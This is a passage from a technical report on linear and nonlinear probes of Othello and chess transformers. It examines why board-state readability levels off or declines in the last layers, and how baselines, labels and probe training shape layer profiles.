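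The average number of wrong squares per board rises from 0.33 to 0.36, or one additional wrong square in every 31 boards. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of fully correct boards would be

$$0.9948^{64}\approx 72\%$$

after block 7 and

$$0.9943^{64}\approx 69\%$$

after block 8. The actual shares are probably higher, because errors cluster. A board with one wrong square is more likely than average to have a second, which leaves more boards with none.

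Clustering also affects how much evidence the 3.7 million readings provide. If the readings were all independent, the difference between the roughly 19,300 errors after block 7 and the 21,200 after block 8 would have a standard error of about 200. The increase in errors would be about nine times the standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

The readings within a game are closely related. Most of the board stays the same from one move to the next, so a probe that misreads a disc at move 40 is likely to misread it at move 41 too. Discs that flip on the same move can also be misread together. All 3,712 readings from one game depend on the same list of moves, so only whole games can count as independent samples.

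Even a weak correlation makes a large difference. If errors within a game have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of readings per game. With $m=3712$ and $\rho=0.01$, the factor is about 38. The standard error becomes roughly six times as large, and the drop shrinks from nine standard errors to 1.5.

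This calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the two accuracies as if they came from different games. In fact both probes read the same 1,000 games, and a game that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A better test counts, for each game $i$, how many more errors the probe makes after block 8 than after block 7. Call this number $d_i$. Its mean is 1.86, and an approximate 95% interval for the mean is

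$$1.86 \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{1000}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d_i$ across games. The interval excludes zero if $s_d$ is below about 30. In terms of accuracy, it has to be narrower than ±0.05 points.

The average game has only about 20 errors at either site, so a standard deviation of 30 for the difference would be surprisingly large. The drop would probably pass this test, but that is a guess and doesn't replace the calculation. Cao and colleagues resample whole games for most of the intervals in their paper, but they give no intervals for these three accuracies.

 

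Passing this test would show only that these two fitted probes differ on games like these. Cao and colleagues fitted another linear probe after block 6 and got 99.37%, against 99.40% in the profile. That difference of 0.03 points at a single site is more than half the size of the drop, though part of it may come from the games, since the two figures use different test sets. They also warn that their studies all draw on the same first one or two percent of the game collection, and that changing the random seed is not a replication. Showing that the drop is a property of the network would require several probes per site, trained on different games, and an interval for the drop that still excludes zero once it includes the variation between fits.

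The other studies add a little evidence about the late drop. Nanda and colleagues' profile also peaks after block 7 and is lower after block 8, but because of rounding, the drop could be anything from almost nothing to 0.2 points. The port that Cao and colleagues used seems to come from the same network, so the agreement makes it less likely that the drop is an accident of probe fitting, but the pattern may not extend to other networks. In Hazineh and colleagues' separately trained network, accuracy is 99.5% after each of the last three blocks, though rounding could hide a drop or gain of 0.05 points.

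### Reports that accuracy rises with depth

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained an 8-block Othello network on random games and fitted linear probes at every layer. They plot results for two seeds and report that accuracy increases with depth. Chawla and colleagues, who trained one network for each game or pair of games, also report that probes do worse on earlier layers than on later ones.

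Neither statement conflicts with a plateau. A profile that climbs from 91% to 99.5% and then stays level also increases over the layers, and a change of 0.05 points would be invisible on a plot that has to show the whole climb. Nanda and colleagues themselves write that board accuracy and flipped-disc accuracy improve "from layer to layer", although both of their profiles end below their peak. Chawla and colleagues compare early layers with late ones, which leaves open what happens between blocks 7 and 8. (On squares where two rule sets disagree, their networks do have a clear peak before the end.)

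### Flipped discs

For the flipped-disc profile, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the latest move had flipped the disc on each square. Few squares flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted flips that are real) and recall (the share of real flips that the probe detects).

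The score rises from 74.8 at the first site to 97.1 at the sixth, then falls to 96.8 and 96.3. The shortfall from a perfect score thus grows by more than a quarter, from 2.9 to 3.7. The decline is larger than in the board profile and continues over two consecutive steps, so it is less likely to be a chance result of fitting, but the same cautions about intervals and repeated fits apply.

A decline in probe accuracy makes more sense for flips than for the board. The set of flipped discs is the difference between the previous board and the current one, so it is useful while the network is updating the board. The legal moves depend only on the new board, so once the update is complete, later blocks could overwrite the record of flips without hurting the prediction, as long as no later position uses it.

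Du and colleagues searched for sparse-autoencoder features that predict whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it, as with any disc in a corner. Using 104,000 board states, they found the most such features in layers 2 to 4 and few in layers 5 to 8. This is weak evidence about linear decodability, because a probe can combine many features, while their search scored one feature at a time. The results also varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may track something simpler, such as occupied corners and edges.

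### What the nonlinear probes add

In the published results, nonlinear probes become less accurate in later layers, in one case by far more than linear probes do. Their accuracy should hold steady if later blocks changed only the format of the board state.

In Nanda and colleagues' nonlinear probe results, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 98.3% at the last step, which is from block 6 to block 7 if their profile starts at the embedding. Li and colleagues measured the same network with the same kind of probe and found a slight rise there, from 98.2% to 98.3%. The two groups' figures differ by as much as 1.1 points at other blocks, so a drop of 0.4 points in one of them is weak evidence of a real decline.

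The larger drop comes one block later, where the accuracy of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe falls from 98.3% after block 7 to 95.4% after block 8, raising the number of wrong squares per board from 1.1 to 2.9. But a linear probe on relative labels is 99.5% accurate after block 8. The board is clearly still readable there, so the explanation for the drop must involve the absolute labels or the fit of the probe.

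To name a disc's absolute colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is. Let $r$ be a linear score that is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours", and let $\tau$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. If $r$ always lies between $-R$ and $R$, then

$$\tau r=\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(r+R\tau)-\text{ReLU}(-r+R\tau)-\text{ReLU}(r-R\tau)+\text{ReLU}(-r-R\tau)\big]$$

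A nonlinear probe can convert relative colours to absolute ones with four hidden units per square, and pass on the score for "empty" with two more. If whose turn it is can be read cleanly with a linear probe, a nonlinear probe on absolute labels could be nearly as accurate as a linear probe on relative labels.

After block 8, the nonlinear probe is four points less accurate than the linear one. Which colour is to move may have become harder to decode, which would make sense because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent, not on the current player's colour. Alternatively, the nonlinear probe's training may not have found a good solution. That probe trails the linear one at every block, so poor training may be lowering its accuracy throughout.

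These profiles therefore do not support the idea that only the linear format changes, but they cannot rule it out for the relative board, because converting relative labels to absolute ones requires knowing whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe on relative labels at each site would test the idea more cleanly.

Probe accuracy declines earlier and more gradually in Li and colleagues' championship network. Nonlinear probe accuracy peaks at 90.6% after block 4 and falls at every later block, to 87.6% after block 8. Four attention layers still follow the peak, so the argument that no later layer needs the board state does not explain the decline well. The network learned from far fewer games and had to predict which moves strong players choose, so its later blocks may fill the residual stream with other features. Whose turn it is may also become less readable in this network, and the accuracies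 alone cannot separate these explanations.

### Networks with fewer blocks

Layer-by-layer probe accuracy from a single 8-block network is not enough to determine whether accuracy levels off because the network has nearly finished computing the board state or because the later blocks are close to the output. Comparing networks of different depths can help, since block 4 is halfway through an 8-block network but is the last block of a 4-block network.

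Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 8 blocks and either 1 or 8 attention heads per block on more than 20 million random games. The smallest network, with one block and one head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones exceeded 99%. When they fitted relative-label probes at every layer, accuracy at a given block hardly depended on how many blocks came after it. For example, networks with 1, 4 and 8 blocks had similar probe accuracy and loss after the first block.

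Probe accuracy after four blocks is about the same in a 4-block network as in an 8-block network, which would put the 4-block network at roughly 98%. The networks therefore seem to build the board state at a similar pace regardless of depth. The plateau in the 8-block network then seems to occur because few errors remain to correct.

The comparison also limits how much readability a block can lose by being last. The only block in a 1-block network feeds its output straight into the prediction, yet its probe accuracy is not well below the 91% found after the first block of a deeper network. A loss of a few hundredths of a point is still possible, since Hazineh and colleagues describe the accuracies only as similar. Networks with 12 or 16 blocks would be more informative because several blocks would remain after the board became almost fully readable, making a slow decline easier to detect.

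## Clearer peaks before the last layer: chess models and models trained on two rule sets

An 8-block chess model provides the deeper network missing from the Othello comparison, and its late decline in readability is clearer. The board is most readable after block 6, and the error rate may have doubled by block 8. In an Othello network trained on two sets of rules at once, the decline starts one block earlier, but only on the squares where the two rule sets disagree.

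### Chess models trained on game text

For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen trained two transformers, one with 8 blocks and one with 16, on 16 million human games from Lichess. Both are as wide as Othello-GPT and predict the next character from a set of 32. The smaller model makes a legal move 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, about 1300 Elo on the usual chess rating scale, they score 46% and 64% respectively. Karvonen checked 100 of their games and found that by the tenth turn, none of them matched a game in the training data, so the models can't be replaying memorized games.

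The probes sort each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either side. Karvonen trained them on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. To get relative labels, he fitted one set of probes at points where White is to move and another where Black is. Within a set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the labels need no sign flips. In an earlier blog version of the work, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, he also fitted a linear probe for absolute colour across both players' turns, and it reached only 86%.

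The best relative-label probe gets 99.1% of squares right in the 8-block model and 99.6% in the 16-block model, which is an average of 0.6 and 0.3 wrong squares per board. The best probes on untrained copies of the two models score about 75%. Accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the 8-block model, while the 16-block model does not reach a comparable accuracy until layer 12.

The code in Karvonen's repository, *chess_llm_interpretability*, reads the residual stream at the end of each block and adds 1 to TransformerLens's layer numbers before plotting, so layers 6 and 12 here refer to the residual stream after blocks 6 and 12. The repository also contains the only printed values for each layer of the 8-block model, in a test that retrains the probes and compares their accuracy with an expected figure.

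| Expected accuracy (%) after block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 13 classes per square | 74.5 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| Skill of the White player, 2 classes | 64.5 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 70.9 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 |

The board becomes linearly readable later in the chess model than in the Othello model. A linear probe reads 91% of an Othello board after the first block, but after the first two blocks of the chess model it does no better than on an untrained network. Probe accuracy then rises by almost 12 points in block 6 alone. Part of the delay probably comes from the text format, since the early blocks have to combine characters into moves before they can compute how a move changed the board.

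Accuracy falls by 2.0 points from block 6 to block 8, and the average number of wrong squares per board rises from 1.2 to 2.5. These figures are rough because Karvonen kept the test fast by training the probes for two passes over 5,000 games instead of the paper's five passes over 10,000. He notes in the code that the probes have not converged. The test also accepts any result within 3 points of the expected value, a margin larger than the 2.0-point fall.

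A fully trained probe after block 6 scores 99.07% in the same repository, so the short training lowers accuracy there by about one point. The true fall from block 6 to block 8 depends on how much the short training lowers accuracy after block 8: it is about three points if there is no effect, and zero if the effect is three points. Karvonen's statement that accuracy peaks at layer 6 is based on the fully trained probes, so some fall is likely, but it could be anywhere up to about three points. Even a fall of half a point would be ten times the drop in Othello-GPT.

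### Player skill and what the last block needs

In human games, unlike random ones, the players' strength helps to predict their moves. Karvonen trained a second linear probe to tell whether the White player was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 88.6% of the time in the 8-block model and 90.5% in the 16-block model, compared with about 70% in untrained models. In both trained models it is most accurate at the final layer. Oddly, skill probes on the untrained models also improve with depth.

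The skill and board probes read the same residual stream. If vectors in the last blocks were harder for any probe to fit, skill should have become less readable too, but it did not. This makes a general fitting problem less likely, though the control is imperfect because one two-way label is much easier to learn than 64 labels with 13 classes each.

Karvonen hypothesizes that the two peaks arise because the model computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of the player's skill. In the final layers, the skill estimate may then influence which of those moves the model selects. This would explain why skill is most readable at the end, but not why the board becomes less readable, because a skill estimate can be added to the residual stream without disturbing what is already there.

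The last blocks may also overwrite board details that the prediction no longer needs. This explanation is more plausible for chess than for Othello because of the chess format. Karvonen's White probes read the network at the period before White's move, as in "2." before "Nf3". At that position the model has to predict only "N". It predicts the "f" and the "3" at the next two positions, where later attention layers can still read what the middle blocks stored at the period. So after the last attention layer, the vector at the period only has to support a choice among a handful of characters, whereas Othello-GPT's last vector has to rank up to 60 squares.

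Karvonen's probe results by piece type fit the idea that usefulness for predicting the next move affects readability. After block 6 of the 8-block model, the probe's F1 score is higher for the pieces of the player to move than for the opponent's, across all six piece types. The scores are 0.997 and 0.980 for pawns, and 0.998 and 0.985 for kings. The same pattern appears after block 12 of the 16-block model for every type except pawns. Players can only move their own pieces, so those pieces matter most for predicting the next move. Another possible explanation is that the opponent has just moved, and the network may not have finished updating the board for that move. Scores from a single layer can't show which explanation is right.

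The parallel and overwriting hypotheses could both be true. To test the first, one could fit probes for legal or likely moves after every block. If the network finishes computing the board before it starts computing moves, the move probes should improve only after the board probe has levelled off. If it computes both at once, the probes should improve together. To test the second, one could compare errors after blocks 6 and 8 square by square. If overwriting causes the decline, the new errors should fall on pieces that don't affect the next character, such as a blocked pawn far from the current play. Retraining the model with one token per move would be a stronger test. The last vector would then need to hold much more information about the board, so the decline should shrink if overwriting is the cause.

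Interference from the extra features needed to predict human moves remains a third possibility. It could also explain the sustained decline in Li and colleagues' championship network. But these two networks trained on human games differ from the ones trained on random Othello games in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. A chess model trained on random legal moves would separate the effect of the game from the effect of the players.

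### Why the deeper chess model finishes the board later

The board becomes 99% readable after six blocks in the 8-block model and after about twelve in the 16-block model, which is three quarters of the total depth in both cases. The two models have the same width, so the 16-block model could in principle reach this level by block 6 and use the other ten blocks to choose a move.

Karvonen calls this delay surprising, since it might seem most efficient to compute the board as early as possible and then use it. In a blog post, Karvonen interprets the delay as a sign that the network computes many things in parallel. On this view, each block works on the board alongside other computations, and a network with more blocks spreads all of that work across them.

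The training loss depends only on the final prediction, so it doesn't directly favor computing board features early. Because of the skip connections, an earlier or later block can write the same feature with the same effect on the output, as long as every component that needs the feature comes afterwards. Greater accuracy explains part of the delay, since the deeper model's best probe makes fewer than half as many errors as the shallower model's. But it can't explain all of it, because the deeper model also needs more blocks to reach the accuracy that the shallower model reaches at block 6.

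An opposing argument is that a feature computed early is available to more of the later layers, which implies that stronger play should go with earlier computation. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, credits this argument to the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Litman tested something close to it in Maia-3, an 8-block chess transformer that imitates human players and takes an Elo rating as input, so the same weights can play at different strengths. He removed each attention head in turn, measured how much the score of a move changed, and averaged the depth of the heads weighted by those changes. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average deeper by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, depending on the piece.

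So the expected advantage of early computation did not appear there either. The comparison is loose because Maia-3 receives the board as input. Litman also measured which heads affect a move, whereas Karvonen measured when a board becomes readable.

The Othello networks of Hazineh and colleagues appear to do the opposite. Their board accuracy after a given block was about the same with 4 blocks as with 8. If the chess pattern applied, the 4-block network should have been well ahead after three blocks.

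The two results may still be consistent. An Othello board needs six or seven blocks to become almost fully readable, so none of Hazineh and colleagues' networks had many blocks to spare. Without spare blocks, each block has to compute as much of the board as it can, so the board becomes readable at a similar rate in networks of different depths. The 16-block chess model has ten more blocks than it needs, so it can leave part of the computation to later blocks without losing accuracy. If this is right, the board should become readable more slowly in a 16-block Othello network than in an 8-block one, and faster in a 4-block chess model than in Karvonen's.

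A plotting notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* refers to probe results for a 6-block chess model that the paper does not report. A peak at block 4 or 5 in that model would support the idea that chess models stretch or compress the computation to fit their depth. Until someone publishes such results, the evidence for this pattern comes from one trained network at each depth, and networks of the same depth might also differ if trained from different random weights.

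### Squares on which two rule sets disagree

Chawla and colleagues trained a network on two games that share the same move tokens, so a list of moves does not determine a single board. Half of its 40 million training games follow the normal rules, which they call Classic. The other half follow NoMidFlip, which has the same starting position and test for a legal move but flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.

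Suppose Black has a disc on A1, White has discs on B1, C1 and D1, and Black plays E1. In Classic, all three white discs turn black, while in NoMidFlip only B1 and D1 do. Lines of one or two discs flip the same way under both rules, so the two boards stay identical until someone traps a line of three or more. After that, the game can still continue for many moves that are legal on both boards. Such a move sequence is ambiguous because it is legal in both games but produces a different board in each.

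The network's training loss requires it to take both boards into account. Write $V_g(s)$ for the set of legal moves in game $g$ after the list $s$. The best possible prediction for the next move $x$ is

$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb 1[x\in V_g(s)]}{|V_g(s)|}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the move is legal in that game and 0 otherwise. For example, let Classic have a probability of 0.6 and 10 legal moves, and let NoMidFlip have a probability of 0.4 and 12 legal moves. A move that is legal in both should get 0.06 + 0.033, or about 9.3%, and a move that is legal only in NoMidFlip should get 3.3%.

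Chawla and colleagues tested NoMidFlip probes on ambiguous lists, using only the squares where the two boards differ. Accuracy fell steadily at all layers as the game went on, but the probe after block 5 was the most accurate at every stage. Averaging over all squares hides this peak, since their ordinary board probes do better in later layers.

Three attention layers still follow block 5, so the decline can't be explained by a lack of later layers to read the vector. A second measurement suggests a reason. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a list of moves comes from each game. After blocks 1 to 4, the probes did no better than a baseline that sees only the moves and their order, but after blocks 5 to 8 their estimates were about 90% accurate. Block 5 is therefore the first point where both the conflicting squares and the odds of each game are readable.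 The network can then start to combine them into one set of move probabilities, after which the details of a second board are less useful.

This explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. If Chawla and colleagues fitted the probes to all squares in ordinary NoMidFlip games, where conflicting squares are a minority, the best probe overall may not be the best for those squares. A later block could move information about them into directions that such a probe mostly ignores. Fitting new probes only to conflicting squares would show whether the peak at block 5 remains.

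Later blocks may reorganize this information. Chawla and colleagues compared the directions of the Classic and NoMidFlip probes for each square and found that they differ most on the squares where the games disagree most often. This relationship explains 35% of the variance after block 5, 73% after block 6 and 95% after block 8. However, the relationship is strong at every layer under a second measure of the difference, so the sharp rise may depend on the choice of measure.

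Chawla and colleagues' other pair of games is Classic and DelFlank. In DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs are removed instead of changing colour. Some move lists are legal in both games, but a network will almost never be trained on one that comes from DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, they expect about 19,500 to be legal under Classic rules up to move 5, about 19 up to move 10 and at most one beyond move 12.

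The number of legal moves explains why the odds shift so quickly. In a game of random moves, the probability of a particular move list is the product of $1/|V_g|$ over its turns. If DelFlank allowed exactly twice as many moves as Classic on every turn, ten moves that are legal in both would favour Classic by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The network can then ignore the DelFlank board with almost no loss.

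On these lists, probes after block 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, although the same DelFlank probes are accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. Some of that 67% must come from squares that happen to match in both games. The move list determines both boards, so the 32-point gap reflects what the network has computed from the list. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network settles on Classic early and that its representation of the DelFlank board then degrades. But they report accuracy for only one layer, so it is unclear whether the first few blocks ever represent the DelFlank board well on these lists.

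### Networks that receive the board as input

Many chess networks take the current position as input, so no block can add information about the board. The contents of each square are also usually easy to read at the start, so a layer profile can show only where this information changes format or is lost. Most studies of these networks therefore probe for concepts that follow from the board but are harder to read from it directly.

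One such concept is the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that a linear probe on the activations of a chess transformer detects pins much better than one on the raw board. The raw board already determines every pin, so the probe on the activations does better only because they represent that information in a more linearly readable form.

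McGrath and colleagues used the same approach in 2022 on AlphaZero, a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. According to Litman, they fitted simple probes for human chess concepts at each depth and at many points during training. Their probes detected the "bishop pair", meaning that a player still has both bishops, most clearly in middle to late layers and only near the end of training. The pattern is similar in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, where probes detect changes in the state of the scene best in the middle layers.

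Information that the output clearly needs can also become less readable in late layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a 15-block transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used the logit lens, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, rather than training a probe to find the best move. This technique passes the activations after each block through the network's own output layers to show which move would rank highest at that point. It tests whether an answer is in a format those layers can use, which is a stricter condition than linear readability.

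On average, the chosen moves get better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose from 609 Elo after block 1 to about 1,000 after block 6, barely changed until block 11, and then climbed to 2,268 at the output. But on many chess puzzles with a single best move, the network chose that move in some middle layer and a different move at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using strict criteria meant to exclude lucky guesses, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

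In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the stricter collection, the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one, and almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. In 63.4% of cases, the correct move was still the network's choice after the last attention layer, so only the final MLP layer could have overturned it.

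The solution remains in the activations. Sandmann and colleagues trained probes to predict the later moves of the winning line, and the probes worked similarly well on forgotten and solved puzzles. The late layers seem to override the solution by adding a preference for safe play. When the researchers steered the activations against that preference, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

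This differs from the suggested explanation for the chess models that read text, which is that late blocks lose board details because the prediction doesn't depend on them. Leela's training target would put almost all its weight on the winning move, so the training loss penalizes the network for overriding that move. A late decline therefore doesn't prove that the network had finished using the information.

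## Baselines, labels and probe training: what can change the shape of a layer profile

The choice of labels can determine whether a layer profile rises or falls. In Hazineh and colleagues' 8-block Othello network, linear-probe accuracy on relative labels rises from 90.8% after the first block to 99.5% after the last. On absolute labels it falls slightly, from 75.7% to 74.9%, although the probes read the same activations. Baselines and training settings can also change a profile, sometimes by more than the later-layer declines this report seeks to explain.

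### Why a linear probe cannot read absolute colour

Let $r$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc. As before, $\tau$ is $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black if the two signs agree and white if they differ. This function is an exclusive-or, and no linear classifier can compute it from $r$ and $\tau$. Suppose a probe answers "black" whenever $ar+b\tau+k$ is positive. To be right in both cases where the disc is black, it needs

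$$a+b+k>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+k>0$$

Adding these gives $k>0$. The two cases where the disc is white need

$$a-b+k<0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+k<0$$

which add up to $k<0$, so no choice of weights works for all four. The network could compute the product itself and write it to the residual stream, where a linear probe would find it. But it has little reason to, because relative colours are enough to work out the legal moves.

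A linear probe can still separate empty squares from filled ones. After $t$ moves the board holds $4+t$ discs, so over a whole game about 53% of squares are filled and 47% are empty. (Always answering "empty" is therefore about 47% accurate, not 53% as stated earlier. Li and colleagues print 52.95% for this guess in their text and a 47% error rate in a footnote, and the disc count shows that 52.95% is the error rate.) A probe that gets every empty square right and guesses the colour of every disc should score

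$$0.47+0.53\times0.5\approx0.73$$

Nanda and colleagues measured between 74.8% and 75.0% after each of the first six blocks.

The remaining one or two points could come from whose turn it is. The player who has just moved usually has more discs, because they have just added one and flipped others. If an average move flips $F$ discs, it changes the mover's lead by $1+2F$. When the players alternate, the average lead just after a move is half of that, or $F+\tfrac12$. A linear probe can therefore gain $(F+\tfrac12)/128$ in accuracy over the 64 squares by giving every disc the colour of the player who just moved. Every legal move flips at least one disc, so the gain is at least 1.2 points. With two flips per move it is 2.0 points, for a total of about 75.4%.

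So nearly all of the absolute-label probe's accuracy in these two studies could come from information about which squares are filled and whose turn it is. Both are available early in the network, which would explain the flat profile. If the player to move became harder to read in later blocks, accuracy would fall by up to about two points. The fall in Hazineh and colleagues' network is within that range, at 0.8 points, and most of it comes after block 5.

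Relative labels can also be wrong. Nanda and colleagues flip them on every other move, which gives incorrect labels after a pass. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, Othello-GPT's top prediction is still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, so the network usually computes whose turn it is correctly. If it does so only in later blocks, scoring probes against labels based on odd and even moves will count a corrected board as an error and create an artificial decline. Cao and colleagues' labels don't have this fault, so it can't explain the small drop they found after block 8.

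### Untrained networks

Even in an untrained Othello network, random attention layers mix information about every earlier move into the current position. The table compares linear probes on absolute labels, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies. Each column shows results after a given block, and the row for Nanda and colleagues uses the alignment inferred earlier.

| Linear probes, absolute labels (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
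|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, trained on random games | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Li and colleagues, untrained | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Difference between these two rows | 4.8 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Nanda and colleagues, trained | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 | – |

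After the first block of the untrained network, accuracy is 73.3%, almost exactly what a probe gets by finding the filled squares and guessing their colours. It then falls at every later block, by 2.2 points in total. Training cannot have caused this decline. It probably happens because each random block adds clutter to the residual stream, which makes the traces of the moves harder to read.

In the trained network, accuracy peaks after block 3 and then falls by 2.7 points. Subtracting the untrained network's profile moves the peak to block 4 and shrinks the fall to 1.6 points. For Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes, the same subtraction only shrinks the drop after block 8 from 2.9 points to 2.7. This correction is rough, because a trained block may not obscure the board state in the way a random one does.

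Li et al. and Nanda et al. probed the same trained weights with the same labels and the same type of probe, but their figures differ by 3.3 to 4.6 points, so something in the probing procedure must account for the gap. One candidate is the test set. Li et al. split individual positions at random, so positions from one game could end up in both the training and validation data. That overlap may not be enough to explain the gap, since a linear probe has little capacity to memorize games.

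The two studies disagree far more about the untrained network. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe trained on a randomly initialized model, well below their 61.8% baseline, which ignores the activations. They do not explain the gap, but their result is close to the one third expected from guessing uniformly at random among three classes, however common each class is.

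A properly fitted probe should reach at least 47% accuracy by learning to answer "empty" for every square. It should also be able to use the move number, which the embedding contains even without training. These probes therefore most likely never fitted the untrained activations, perhaps because their training failed or because they came from a different network. The code behind the table might settle this. For now, Li and colleagues' 71% to 73% is a more believable baseline for absolute labels. For relative labels, a probe that found the filled squares and called every disc "yours" would score about 75%.

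In chess, Karvonen's best board probes on untrained models also score about 75%, but the results vary widely by piece type. On the untrained 8-block model, the F1 score is 0.82 for empty squares, between 0.63 and 0.69 for kings and rooks, and only 0.49 for the opponent's knights and 0.48 for the opponent's bishops. Kings and rooks tend to stay on their starting squares longer than knights and bishops, so much of the accuracy probably comes from the starting position rather than from the moves.

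Profiles can also rise in untrained networks, as they do for Karvonen's player-skill probes. He doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that each random block computes new nonlinear combinations of the text, some of which happen to correlate with skill. Since the untrained Othello network's profile declines, depth alone can make a profile rise or fall.

The choice of target can also make an untrained network look better than it is. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict the White player's exact rating. The average error was 150 Elo points on the trained model and 215 on an untrained one. The difference looks small because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, a range so narrow that even a poor predictor gets close. He therefore switched to the two-way skill label described earlier, which separates the trained and untrained models much more clearly.

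### A floor that uses only the moves

*How High Is 0.6?* suggests comparing a probe's accuracy with a floor, which is the accuracy of a predictor that uses simple facts about the input and no activations. It builds three floors for Othello. The simplest uses only the square and the move number, and gets 62% of squares right. Adding whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move, raises this to 66%. The richest floor also uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never flips a disc. It reaches about 80%, because it still gets the colour right for about 64% of discs.

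These figures come from the best of several types of predictor. The paper also compares the richest floor with the network using linear predictors only:

| Linear predictor (%) | Absolute labels | Relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement without flips | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Activations of Othello-GPT | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| Both together | 76.7 | 98.9 |

With absolute labels, the probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, and adding the activations to that predictor doesn't improve it. The 74.5% is therefore no evidence that the network has computed any flips. With relative labels, adding the activations improves the predictor by almost 18 points, which is strong evidence that the network has computed flips.

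The distance from the floor to the highest possible accuracy is the headroom. For Othello the maximum is 1, so a probe with accuracy $A$ and a floor of $F$ recovers

$$U=\frac{A-F}{1-F}$$

of the headroom. Taking $F=0.808$ and Hazineh and colleagues' relative-label profile as an illustration, the share recovered after each block is about 52%, 73%, 85%, 91%, 95%, 97%, 97% and 97%. The raw accuracy of 91% after block 1 makes the board look almost finished. On the headroom scale, the network has done only about half of the work that placement alone leaves undone.

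Plotting headroom over a fixed baseline stretches the vertical axis but keeps the points in the same order, so it cannot create or remove a decline. Here it makes every difference about 5.2 times as large, so a drop of 0.05 points becomes 0.26, and its standard error grows by the same factor. A baseline that varies with depth can create or remove a decline, as the untrained Othello network shows.

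The share of headroom a probe recovers also depends on how much information the floor uses. The paper's nonlinear probe on absolute labels is 89% accurate, which recovers 72% of the headroom above the simplest floor but 45% of the headroom above the richest. According to the paper, a floor that also used a rough rule for flips would be higher still.

Training a probe on the floor's features together with the activations could help explain a late decline. Adding those features should restore the probe's accuracy if later blocks lose only the record of who played where, but not if they lose the results of flips. *How High Is 0.6?* fitted this combined probe at only one block for each set of labels, so the test remains to be done.

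### Control tasks

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learns rather than from what the network has computed. To measure this for language models, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trained the same type of probe to predict it. The network cannot have computed these labels, so the probe has to learn them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

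This correction can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second. But the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

An Othello control task could give each of the 60 moves a random label and train the probe to predict the label of the latest move. A linear probe should do this perfectly at the embedding, because 60 move vectors can be linearly independent in 512 dimensions. Later blocks may make the latest move harder to read. Control accuracy would then fall with depth, and selectivity would rise even if the board became no easier to read. A plot of selectivity by layer would therefore need to show control accuracy too.

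Control tasks are most useful for nonlinear probes and small training sets, where the probe has more freedom to learn patterns of its own. A move-based baseline is more informative for a linear probe trained on many games and tested on new ones. Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Karvonen all use untrained networks as controls. This measures what the architecture provides without training, but not how much the probe could learn from arbitrary labels.

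### How the probe is trained

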